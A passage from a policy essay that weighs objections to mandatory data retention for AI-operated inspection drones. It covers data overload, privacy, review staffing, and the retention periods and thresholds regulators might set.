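Opponents can object that keeping instruments produces too much data to handle. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) supports safety cases that developers keep up to date, but lists "continuous evidence overload" among the obstacles, along with a lack of common standards and automated tools. The US defence guidebook also warns of overwhelming amounts of data. A large company can hire people to manage the data, but a maker with ten drones may not be able to.

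Another objection is privacy, since a compulsory archive of drone flights would contain pictures of people who never agreed to be in it. The longer the maker keeps the pictures, the more chances a thief has to steal them. The AI Act addresses this conflict by letting data protection law override its six-month minimum.

Keeping data also doesn't mean that anyone will examine it. No one searched Austin's school-bus video for Waymo's violations until the Atlanta incident. If each of the drone fleet's 10,000 daily flights saved one random 20-second clip, the maker would have almost 56 hours of video to watch every day, enough to occupy seven full-time reviewers. If a law required the clips but not the reviewers, most of the video would go unwatched.

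Different kinds of data also need different retention periods. Suppose a drone misses a cracked insulator in March and the line fails in a December storm. A maker that deleted its logs after six months could not find out why the drone missed the crack. The scores from every flight would take up only about 6,600 gigabytes a year for the whole fleet, so the maker could keep them for as long as the drones are in service, but six months of full recordings would take up about 655 million gigabytes.

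The case for mandatory retention is therefore much stronger for a small core of records than for everything the instruments produce. That core would include the number of missions, each mission's software version and conditions, the scores, and who examined each alarm and what they decided. Raw recordings could have a shorter retention period, with a duty to preserve them after an accident.

Lawmakers could also require evidence for a claim and leave the choice of instrument to the maker, as UL 4600 does. The maker could then replace an old oracle with a better one without waiting for the law to change. But a maker that expects a penalty for every breached threshold has a reason to set loose thresholds, so the authority would have to approve the thresholds and any later changes to them.
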